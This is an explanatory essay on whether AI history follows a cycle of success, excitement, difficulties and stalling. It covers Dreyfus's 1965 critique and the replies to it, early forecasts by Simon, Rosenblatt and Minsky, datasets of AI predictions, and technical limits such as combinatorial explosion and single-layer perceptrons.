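# The cycle of success, excitement, difficulties and stalling in AI history, and whether it predicts future progress

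## The four-phase pattern and who proposed it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, such as playing chess or translating a text. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the mid-1950s. For nearly as long, critics have said that the field repeats a cycle in which a new method produces a striking first result, its inventors promise much more, the work turns out harder than they expected, and progress stalls. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early version of this claim in 1965, and later writers divided the cycle into four phases: success, excitement, difficulties and stalling.

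This four-phase pattern is a claim about history that people also use to argue about the future. They argue that if earlier AI booms ended in a stall, the present one probably will too. The inference depends on the history being right and on a clear idea of what exactly stalls, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### The main approaches and dates

Most of the history concerns two ways of building AI. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. An early example is the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. It stored logical statements as strings of symbols and searched for a chain of permitted steps that would prove a theorem. People have to write down all the knowledge a symbolic program uses, but a programmer can then read it directly.

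A neural network is a program made of connected numerical units. To teach it to recognise the letter A, for example, a training procedure gives it many labelled examples and adjusts the strengths of its connections until the output is mostly right, so nobody has to write a rule for recognising the letter. Frank Rosenblatt proposed an early neural network, the Perceptron, in 1957 (Chauvet, 2018, *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*). Today's chatbots run on far larger ones.

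Expert systems, a branch of symbolic AI, apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task, such as diagnosing a blood infection from test results and symptoms. Companies bought them in large numbers in the 1980s, and the collapse of that market led into an AI winter, a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply.

| Years | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1954 | Georgetown University and IBM demonstrate machine translation from Russian with a small vocabulary |
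| 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches AI as a field |
| 1956–1959 | Logic Theorist, Perceptron and General Problem Solver |
| 1965 | Dreyfus publishes his critique |
| 1966 | ALPAC, a US advisory committee, reports unfavourably on machine translation |
| 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple neural networks |
| 1973 | James Lighthill's report criticises AI research in Britain; the first AI winter sets in around this time |
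| Early to mid-1980s | Companies invest in expert systems; small research groups revive neural networks |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | The expert-system market collapses; second AI winter |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion |
| 2012 | A many-layered neural network wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats a leading professional at the board game Go |
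| 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| 2023–2026 | Companies pour money into large neural networks; the boom is still running in October 2026 |

### Dreyfus's report for RAND

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate the AI work led by Newell and Simon. He gave a talk there in August 1964, and RAND issued the written version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), in December 1965. It opens with Simon's 1957 predictions that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus compared these predictions with the results two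 years before the deadline.

He described a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in research on game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition.

Translation was Dreyfus's model case. By 1954 researchers had a working mechanical dictionary, which translated a text piece by piece. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem, but programs still could not choose the right word from its context or settle on the one grammatical structure that a human reader sees at once. Dreyfus quotes an explanation from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had surveyed the field. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and concluded that a working system was close, but they had solved the easiest problems first. This explains how an honest researcher could make a bad forecast.

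In game playing, Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had done worse. One at Los Alamos played legal but weak chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could see was the move to a full board, on which machines still played badly. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. Problem solving looked similar to Dreyfus. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic, and its successor, the General Problem Solver, could handle small puzzles. But in December 1962 Newell wrote that most of the problems in organising such programs remained unsolved to some extent. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program for proving geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving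 interesting theorems in number theory within three years, a period that had passed by the time Dreyfus wrote.

Pattern recognition does not fit the sequence, since Dreyfus says the field had "no simple early successes". Some programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code or learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but progress was slow from the start. So by his own account, only three of the four areas show the sequence. These three are not independent of each other, because they belong to the same decade and relied on the same generation of computers, and Newell and Simon were central to two of them.

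In 1965, Dreyfus used "recurrent" to mean that the pattern appeared in one branch of AI after another. He had about ten years of history to look at, and no case of a field that stalled, recovered and stalled again. The idea of a cycle over time came later. Chauvet, for example, uses Dreyfus's sentence to introduce a thirty-year cycle.

Dreyfus attributed the pattern to a limit in how computers solved problems. A chess player, he argued, first notices that some part of the board looks promising, then works through the possible moves there one at a time. Computers could do only the second, which Dreyfus called "counting out". He thought this was why they succeeded early at tasks where counting out was enough and ran into difficulties where it was not. He made similar arguments about seeing what is essential in a problem and about tolerating ambiguity in language.

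He wrote that the slowdown suggests "the boundary may be near". Twenty pages later he dropped the "may" and wrote that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He recommended machines that work together with people in the short run and machines other than digital computers in the long run.

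The slowdown alone is not enough to support this conclusion. A run of missed deadlines is good evidence that the next deadline is too early, but it provides very little evidence about whether a limit exists or how far off it is. Dreyfus needed his theory of human thinking to address those questions.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the sharpest reply. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) separated three claims that the report had conflated: that AI has some limit in principle, that it was stagnating, and that the limit was close. Papert flatly denied the stagnation. He complained that Dreyfus had never said how to measure progress or how much of it would count against him, and had relied almost entirely on early papers since reprinted in anthologies. By then, a chess program had beaten Dreyfus. Papert also objected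 to drawing conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the first decade.

Papert was defending his own field, and the memo is a polemic with few measurements of progress beyond the chess result. His question about measurement is still a good one.

### The 2014 assessment

The name for the pattern came almost fifty years later. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) sorted five well-known predictions about AI by the kind of reasoning behind them, and assessed how good each had looked at the time and how it had turned out. They classed Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider who combined philosophical argument with what forecasters call the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases and leaving its own details aside. Dreyfus had done this when he grouped chess,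 theorem proving and translation together and expected the later promises to turn out as the earlier ones had. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the method improves accuracy in at least some domains, but add that people who use it rarely justify grouping the cases together.

They mostly praise Dreyfus, calling his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and crediting him with being right for the right reasons, for example about the trouble computers would have with ambiguous language. But they think he pushed the argument to extremes. By the time they wrote, digital computers could beat any human at chess, produce understandable translations of most passages and win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Ten years later, the case against a nearby boundary was even stronger. In a set of teaching slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural-network systems outperformed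 humans in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all but problem solving. The slides date from May 2024, a few months before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

The praise calls for some caution because the 2014 paper deals with famous predictions, and a sceptic whose warnings proved wrong would be less likely to be famous. According to the paper, outsiders' predictions are most often wrong, and readers in 1965 would have been justified in finding this one implausible.

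Armstrong and colleagues say that AI researchers should have admitted that Dreyfus might be right about some things and started to watch the "success-excitement-difficulties-stalling" cycles in their field "to see if the pattern continued". This is advice to collect evidence, which is much weaker than a forecast. It gives no length for any phase and no probability that a given success will end in a stall, and it leaves open the possibility that the pattern might stop.

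### The objection that Dreyfus always said "never"

Armstrong also posted the Dreyfus case on the discussion site LessWrong, as *AI prediction case study 2*, and the comments there contain a better argument about the value of the pattern than much of the formal literature. One commenter called Dreyfus a professional naysayer whose output is "a constant function" because he answers "never" to every question about AI. The commenter compared him to a program in a machine-learning class exercise. If three quarters of the items in a data set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75% of the time without learning anything, so a serious method has to beat that score. On this view, a forecaster earns credit by doing well over many predictions, and a single success proves little, however eloquent it is.

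The reply repeated the case study's defence of Dreyfus. He may have been a naysayer, but in 1965 he was the most accurate predictor of AI around, and generally for the right reasons. For instance, he saw that human chess players played very differently from the programs. According to the reply, his specific examples and his way of breaking the problem into parts were signs of a good predictor, though admittedly weak ones.

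I̶t̶ would be unfair to reduce the 1965 report to "never".

Dreyfus expected progress on tasks with fully explicit rules, and he thought a chess player with a computer to count out the moves would be formidable. But someone who answered "not within ten years" to all of Simon's predictions out of habit would have scored as well as Dreyfus did, so his accuracy alone cannot show that he understood anything. Any defence of him has to rest on his reasons, which hold up only in part. He was right about why the chess programs of the 1960s played badly. But Deep Blue won in 1997 chiefly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and he had not expected counting out moves to be enough, even on that scale.

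Another commenter said that "never" is not a testable prediction, and proposed asking instead what will happen within a fixed number of years and comparing the answer with the guess that nothing will. Someone replied that "never" is testable, since one counterexample refutes it. That is true, but the counterexample may take decades to arrive, and a prediction with a date is more useful to anyone who has to plan. Predictions based on the four-phase pattern also need dates, because "this will stall" is hard to refute without one.

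### Four things that can stall

Armstrong and colleagues call the last phase of Dreyfus's pattern "disappointment" in one paragraph and "stalling" a few paragraphs later. These are different events, and "stalling" can mean at least four things.

One is capability, meaning what the best systems can do. A capability stall is a period in which this stops improving or improves much more slowly. Dreyfus's remark about chess on a bigger board and Papert's denial are both claims about capability. Any such claim depends on how capability is measured, because a program that still loses to every master may have become much better at beating beginners.

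Dreyfus says he measured failure "solely against the expectations of those working in the field", so his evidence concerns the gap between promise and result. That gap can grow even while capability rises steadily, if the promises were large enough. Simon's chess prediction, for example, had failed by 1967, but chess programs improved over the following decades, and a machine beat the world champion forty years after he made the prediction.

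A stall can also be in funding, meaning a fall in money, jobs or attention, whatever happens to the technical results. Dreyfus did not report a funding stall. He mentions the 16 million dollars for translation as money spent with little to show for it, and the ALPAC report came out only the following year. The AI winters, which many people now think of first when they hear about the pattern, are defined by money and interest. Someone who counts winters to predict what AI systems will be able to do needs a further argument connecting funding and interest to technical progress.

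Research activity, finally, is the amount and kind of work being done, and it can change direction without shrinking. When fully automatic translation began to look hopeless, the Harvard Computation Laboratory dropped its work on Russian and concentrated on English syntax. Papert thought that outsiders regularly mistook this sort of change for stagnation. He wrote that the pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas the engineers of his own day worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane by themselves. Research can also continue where money is scarce. Chauvet describes how small groups kept working on neural networks in the 1970s and early 1980s, when symbolic researchers had almost undisputed control of research funding.

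## From first results to large promises

Each AI boom began with programs that worked. The promises that followed are harder to establish, because writers have repeated the same few forecasts for sixty years, often without the surrounding text, and one of the most famous was probably made up.

### The Logic Theorist and Simon's forecasts

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to set out the principles of mathematics in pure logic. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of the program's proofs was more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the work with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not accept the paper.

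The Logic Theorist searched with heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and was not guaranteed to find an answer. A few years later the logician Hao Wang used a more systematic method, and he reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that an IBM 704 had proved 220 theorems of this elementary kind in three minutes. So the theorems were not especially hard for a machine. The Logic Theorist mattered because its way of searching might also work on problems that had no known systematic method.

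On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a banquet talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which he and Newell published jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon called a problem well-structured if people could state it in numbers and solve it by a known method. Most executive decisions, he said, were ill-structured, like drafting a sick-leave policy. He claimed that researchers now knew, in a limited area, how to program computers to solve ill-structured problems too. His evidence was a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors, a program that played checkers fairly well, some beginner-level chess programs, a machine that composed music, and the Logic Theorist. He warned that successful programs of this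 kind were "still very few".

He then made the four ten-year forecasts that Dreyfus later checked, about chess, mathematics, music and psychology. He also made a much larger claim, without giving a date. He said there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems people had applied their minds to.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Melanie Mitchell quotes this as a plain case of overconfidence in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, found the original less clear. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, and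 Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

This defence is limited, because comparative advantage can make it economical to leave some jobs to people even if machines are better at every job. The context shows that Simon expected people to go on working, but he still thought machines would be technically able to do the work.

The Logic Theorist's successor, the General Problem Solver, compared the present state of a puzzle with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a move that would reduce it. If the move was not yet possible, making it possible became a subgoal. The program used the same routine for every puzzle, but a person had to describe each new one in terms it could use. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* credits the program with setting the paradigm for AI work for almost a decade. Newell himself turned to the limits and inflexibility of these early programs,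 according to the National Academy of Sciences' 1997 memoir *Allen Newell*.

### The perceptron and its publicity

Rosenblatt (1958) explained the perceptron in the magazine of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where he worked. A grid of light-sensitive points serves as the perceptron's eye. Each point connects at random to some of a few hundred "association units", and these feed a response unit that gives one of two answers, for example 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. In the simple version, half of the association units signal for 1 and half for 0, and the response unit gives the answer with the stronger total signal.

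An association unit gains strength whenever it is active, and the units on the winning side gain faster. During training, the experimenter forces the machine to give the correct answer for each example, so squares strengthen units on one side and circles strengthen units on the other. A new square tends to activate many of the units that earlier squares strengthened. The machine can therefore classify a new figure in a new position without storing pictures to compare it with.

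Rosenblatt calculated how well this should work with 100 association units on each side and 100 training examples of each shape. The machine would have a 92% chance of being right about a figure from its training and an 85% chance with a new one, compared with 50% for guessing. With unlimited training, both probabilities would converge on 88.7%, and adding units would bring performance closer to perfect. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 had confirmed the main predictions.

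Rosenblatt's claims went much further. He opened the article by announcing a machine "capable of perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control". The perceptron that learned squares and circles did need human training. Left alone, it drifted towards giving the same answer to every input. Rosenblatt had a proof that a modified version, in which the units' strength decayed over time, would sort its surroundings into meaningful classes by itself. But he was still simulating that version, and expected to have a working model within a year.

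He then listed possible uses, including reading handwriting, obeying spoken commands, translating speech, summarising documents for libraries, piloting aircraft and describing other planets from a spacecraft. Near the end he said that such speculation could not really be evaluated yet, and that he did not expect practical applications "in the immediate future".

The *New York Times* reported in 1958, as Mitchell quotes it, that the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper attributed this expectation to the Navy, which had supported the project since July 1957, though people often treat it as Rosenblatt's promise. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* gives the newspaper's 13 July headline as "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" and describes the Mark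 I Perceptron as a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors.

Rosenblatt was largely right about what machines developed from his would do. Today's neural networks recognise speech and translate between languages, as Mitchell notes. But he gave almost no dates, saying only that the next stage might take two years or ten, so readers in 1958 could not tell from his predictions that the wait would be half a century.

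### Minsky's forecasts and the *Life* quotation

Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He cited machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary-language expressions. Muehlhauser confirmed both statements by tracing them to their sources.

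Minsky's best-known forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", one able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years.

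Minsky denied having said it. He wrote a rebuttal at the time, according to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers throughout his visits, yet Darrach described the robot going from office to office. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Another historian wrote that Shakey could barely navigate a straight corridor, whereas Darrach described it as ready to explore the Moon.

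Minsky later said that in those days he had held a view he credited to his colleague John McCarthy, that building an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. That is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1967, and the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky repeating McCarthy's estimate dates from 1981. It is sensible to drop the 1970 quotation and judge Minsky by the 1967 one, which was still far too optimistic.

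### XCON and the Fifth Generation

A commercial success supported the boom of the early 1980s. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used an expert system called R1, also known as XCON, to configure customers' orders. A DEC computer came as many separate components, and the program applied rules about which ones had to go together. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser, R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and estimated its savings at about $10 million a year.

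These estimates date from a boom, and a company has reasons to report that its investment paid off. Still, XCON did useful work at a large firm for several years, which is more than laboratory puzzle solvers had achieved.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium and a military programme called the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain restored funding it had cut in the 1970s. According to Russell and Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The Fifth Generation project did not meet its aims.

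Muehlhauser thinks that most of this excitement was about profitable programs for narrow jobs, and much less of it about human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from growing computer power and had little to do with expert systems. Mitchell, however, describes the Strategic Computing Initiative as funding for progress towards general AI. Japan's plan was also ambitious. Muehlhauser and Mitchell can both be right, since governments and corporate buyers wanted different things.

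Minsky's readers in 1967 expected a thinking machine, while a company that bought expert systems in 1985 expected a return on its money. Anyone who treats these as repeats of the same excitement phase in the four-phase pattern is comparing a failed scientific forecast with a disappointing product.

### Why a real success misleads

Mitchell traces overconfidence about AI to four fallacies. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program is a first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", borrowing the term from Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

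The early researchers had an argument for the continuum. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that AI scientists in the 1950s and 1960s believed great chess playing contained the core of human thought. They thought that if they could find the principles there, they could apply them everywhere. If they had been right, a good chess program would have been a first step. But the method Deep Blue used to win was of little use for holding a conversation.

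The monkey comparison does not fit some cases, though. The perceptron was a first step towards today's systems, and in 1958 it did not look obviously more promising than the Logic Theorist. One of Mitchell's examples is the description of GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3's successors do a far wider range of tasks, so this example now looks weaker than her others, Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. The mistake is to assume that a success will generalise, because the success alone does not show whether it will.

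Another fallacy is to assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers can match adults at checkers or intelligence tests much more readily than they can match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained that evolution has had about a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, which people do without noticing, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. Researchers naturally demonstrated their programs on logic and chess, which educated people find hard, so an audience could easily and wrongly conclude that the hardest problems had been solved. Simon once said that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother, but recognising faces turned out to be one of the hard problems for machines.

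Mitchell's third concern is language. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers used "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may convince himself that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it had something to do with understanding. The same complaint could be made about the name "General Problem Solver" and Rosenblatt's statement that a perceptron would form "concepts". Mitchell extends the point to tests. A program that beats human scores on a "reading comprehension" data set may have found statistical shortcuts in the questions, but the press will report that computers read better than people.

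Mitchell also rejects the idea that intelligence is entirely in the brain and could in principle exist without a body. Newell and Simon assumed something close to this when they proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a digital computer, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If they were right, work on theorem provers already addresses the central part of the problem, and robots' eyes and hands can be added later. This idea is the hardest of the four to assess. Language models have become very capable without bodies, which is evidence against a strong version of Mitchell's view, but weaker evidence about tasks such as housework.

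### Money and publicity

Researchers made large promises partly out of honest error and partly because they needed money. Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the pressure to *Fortune* in 1982, while the boom was still growing. When funding was hard to get, he said, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that the new fad would raise romantic expectations and end in great disappointment, "as happened before".

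Other insiders agreed with him. At a panel discussion in 1984, McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among researchers with more than a few years in the field, and warned of an "AI winter" if the field did not discipline itself and educate the public. So the term comes from AI researchers who, near the height of the excitement, were trying to prevent such a winter.

Researchers whose funding is in danger may want to sound promising to sponsors while also sounding harmless to the public. In June 1972, ten men from machine-intelligence research and related industries, including McCarthy, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the threats their work might pose to humanity. They raised several risks and then said it was too early to speculate about them. Powell (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* that this was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding.

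Even if nobody exaggerated, the public record would lean towards optimism, because people with exciting opinions are more likely to publish them. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, used its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* to compare public statements about human-level AI with surveys of similar groups. The median dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later than those in the statements. The groups were only roughly matched, and about half the surveys showed no real difference, but the overall difference is consistent with optimists being more likely to volunteer their views.

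### How widespread the optimism was

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, rather than relying only on famous quotations. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range, and sorted the forecasters into experts in AI or related fields and non-experts such as journalists.

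| Who made the forecast | Forecasts | Human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| All | 95 | 34 (36%) |

The British mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly predicted major advances in machine intelligence 16 to 24 years ahead. Muehlhauser found that in 1959 Good guessed a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, in 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994.

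A common explanation for predictions that AI is twenty years away is that this is close enough to make the forecaster's work sound important but too far off for anyone to check during his career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster of such predictions among experts weak evidence for a preference of this kind. They also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan. Their main conclusion was that expertise did not help. Experts disagreed with each other by fifty years or more, and their dates were spread over time in much the same way as those of non-experts. Psychologists would predict this for a task in which nobody gets feedback on earlier guesses.

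AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person from the data, which left 65 predictions. Finer categories show differences between groups. For forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 for researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and 2051 for other AI researchers. The median is about 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but each of these two groups has only six people, so the exact dates mean little. Armstrong and Sotala's two large groups had mixed optimists and pessimists, which helps to explain why the groups looked alike.

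Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed were spread much like the whole set, and suspected that recent forecasts shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why the finding does not support the suspicion. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people forecast AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three batches of ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two batches of twenty-year forecasts and one of thirty-year forecasts. Ten-year forecasts make up half the failures but only a third of all the forecasts, even though people forecast the same way each time. So if the failures look like the full set, the older and newer forecasts must have differed. When AI Impacts directly compared forecasts from before and after 2000, it found them similar, which is a better reason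 to suspect the recent ones.

This collection has little on the first boom, with only six predictions from before 1980. All six put AI less than 30 years away, which is the median for the whole collection. AI Impacts calculated a 1.6% chance that all six would fall below the median by luck. The early public forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones, but six statements cannot show what the rest of the field believed.

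A survey from 1972 is better evidence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. AI Impacts counts 63 of them as respondents. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer was fifty years, longer than the median in almost every survey since.

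The poll has weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method. There was apparently no option between 20 and 50 years, so anyone who expected 35 had to choose one of those, and the true median may have been lower. The respondents had also seen sixteen years of slow progress since the Dartmouth workshop, and might have answered differently in 1960. More than a quarter of them still expected human-level AI by 1992. Even so, the poll, taken a year before the Lighthill report, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field expected thinking machines within a decade or two.

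Muehlhauser reached a similar view from his reading. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and thinks later writers commonly exaggerate what some of the best-known forecasts from those years implied. Most early AI papers gave no timetable. Whether Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, counts as an optimist or a sceptic depends on which quotation is used. Mitchell counts him among the optimists because he said in 1961 that something not far from the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts him among the sceptics, citing a 1963 article in which Shannon said that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Shannon may have had in mind robots with less than human intelligence, or he may have changed his mind.

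McCarthy and Minsky also failed to persuade people who heard them in person. One was John Pierce, who joined them at a panel in 1961. He directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the subject for less than 15 hours at the time and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have held views closer to Shannon's and Pierce's, particularly after Dreyfus's report appeared. He admits he cannot know, because he read them all already knowing how the next fifty years turned out.

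## Why progress slowed: the technical difficulties

Pierce had asked how long people would have to wait, and the answer depended on what stood in the way. Faster computers or more data were enough to overcome some obstacles, but others required a new idea. Researchers found it hard to tell in advance which kind they were facing.

### Combinatorial explosion

Many early programs solved problems by search. They listed the possible first steps, then the possible steps after each of those, and so on until a path reached the goal. With 10 options at every step, there are 100 paths after two steps and 10 billion after ten. A computer 1,000 times faster can search only three more steps in the same time. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

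Discarding options early helps much more than using a faster computer. If a program could safely ignore seven of the ten options at each step, a ten-step search would have only 59,049 paths, and the original computer could look nearly 21 steps ahead. This is why researchers were interested in heuristics for choosing which options to ignore.

Checkers needed little pruning. Dreyfus explained that the rules force captures and the pieces block each other, so a program could look up to twenty moves ahead. Chess was much harder, because a pruning rule strict enough to keep the search manageable sometimes discarded the winning move. For example, sacrificing the queen is usually a blunder, so a sensible rule excludes it. Newell suggested in 1955 that a program should occasionally consider such a sacrifice at random. Dreyfus objected that it should consider one when the position makes it relevant,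 but nobody knew how to program a computer to judge that.

Sometimes the programmers did the pruning themselves. For one logic program, Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" ones, which changed a formula a lot, and four "inessential" ones, which changed it slightly. The program solved a simplified problem with the essential operations, then used that solution as a plan for the full problem. Dreyfus pointed out that the insight lay in the sorting, which people had done before the program ran.

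The British mathematician James Lighthill attributed AI's disappointments in general to the combinatorial explosion. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several responses to it. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers. In his view, only heuristic methods worked, and these depended on large amounts of stored human knowledge. For instance, a program looking for a route through a network of points needed a person's estimate of how close each point was to the goal. Lighthill considered this a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI.

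Lighthill had studied AI for two months and, as McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, claimed no previous acquaintance with it. McCarthy also protested that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He had a point, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had described chess as a search among exponentially growing possibilities. But recognising the problem did not give them a way around it. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues write in *A Brief History of AI* (2022) that researchers commonly assumed bigger problems would need only faster hardware and more memory, until work on computational complexity, the study of how the effort a problem requires grows with its size, proved them wrong.

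For chess, computing power was eventually almost enough, as Deep Blue showed. Go has far more options at each turn, and AlphaGo needed a new idea as well as data and computing power. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and searched from there, which is close to the two-stage behaviour Dreyfus had described in human chess players. The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact that no program can remove, but programs have become much better at choosing which possibilities to ignore.

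### What a single-layer perceptron cannot do

Neural networks had a limit that no amount of computing power could overcome. A single unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) illustrates this with a seesaw that has seven places for pebbles. A pebble three places right of the pivot counts as +3, a pebble three places left counts as −3, and the seesaw tips right if the total is above 0.

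The standard example of something a single unit cannot compute is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A staircase light with a switch at each end can work this way, so that it is on only when exactly one switch is up. To compute exclusive-or, a unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* would have to satisfy four conditions.

| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition |
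|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Because *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*, but the last condition requires the opposite. No choice of weights will work, however many examples the unit is trained on.

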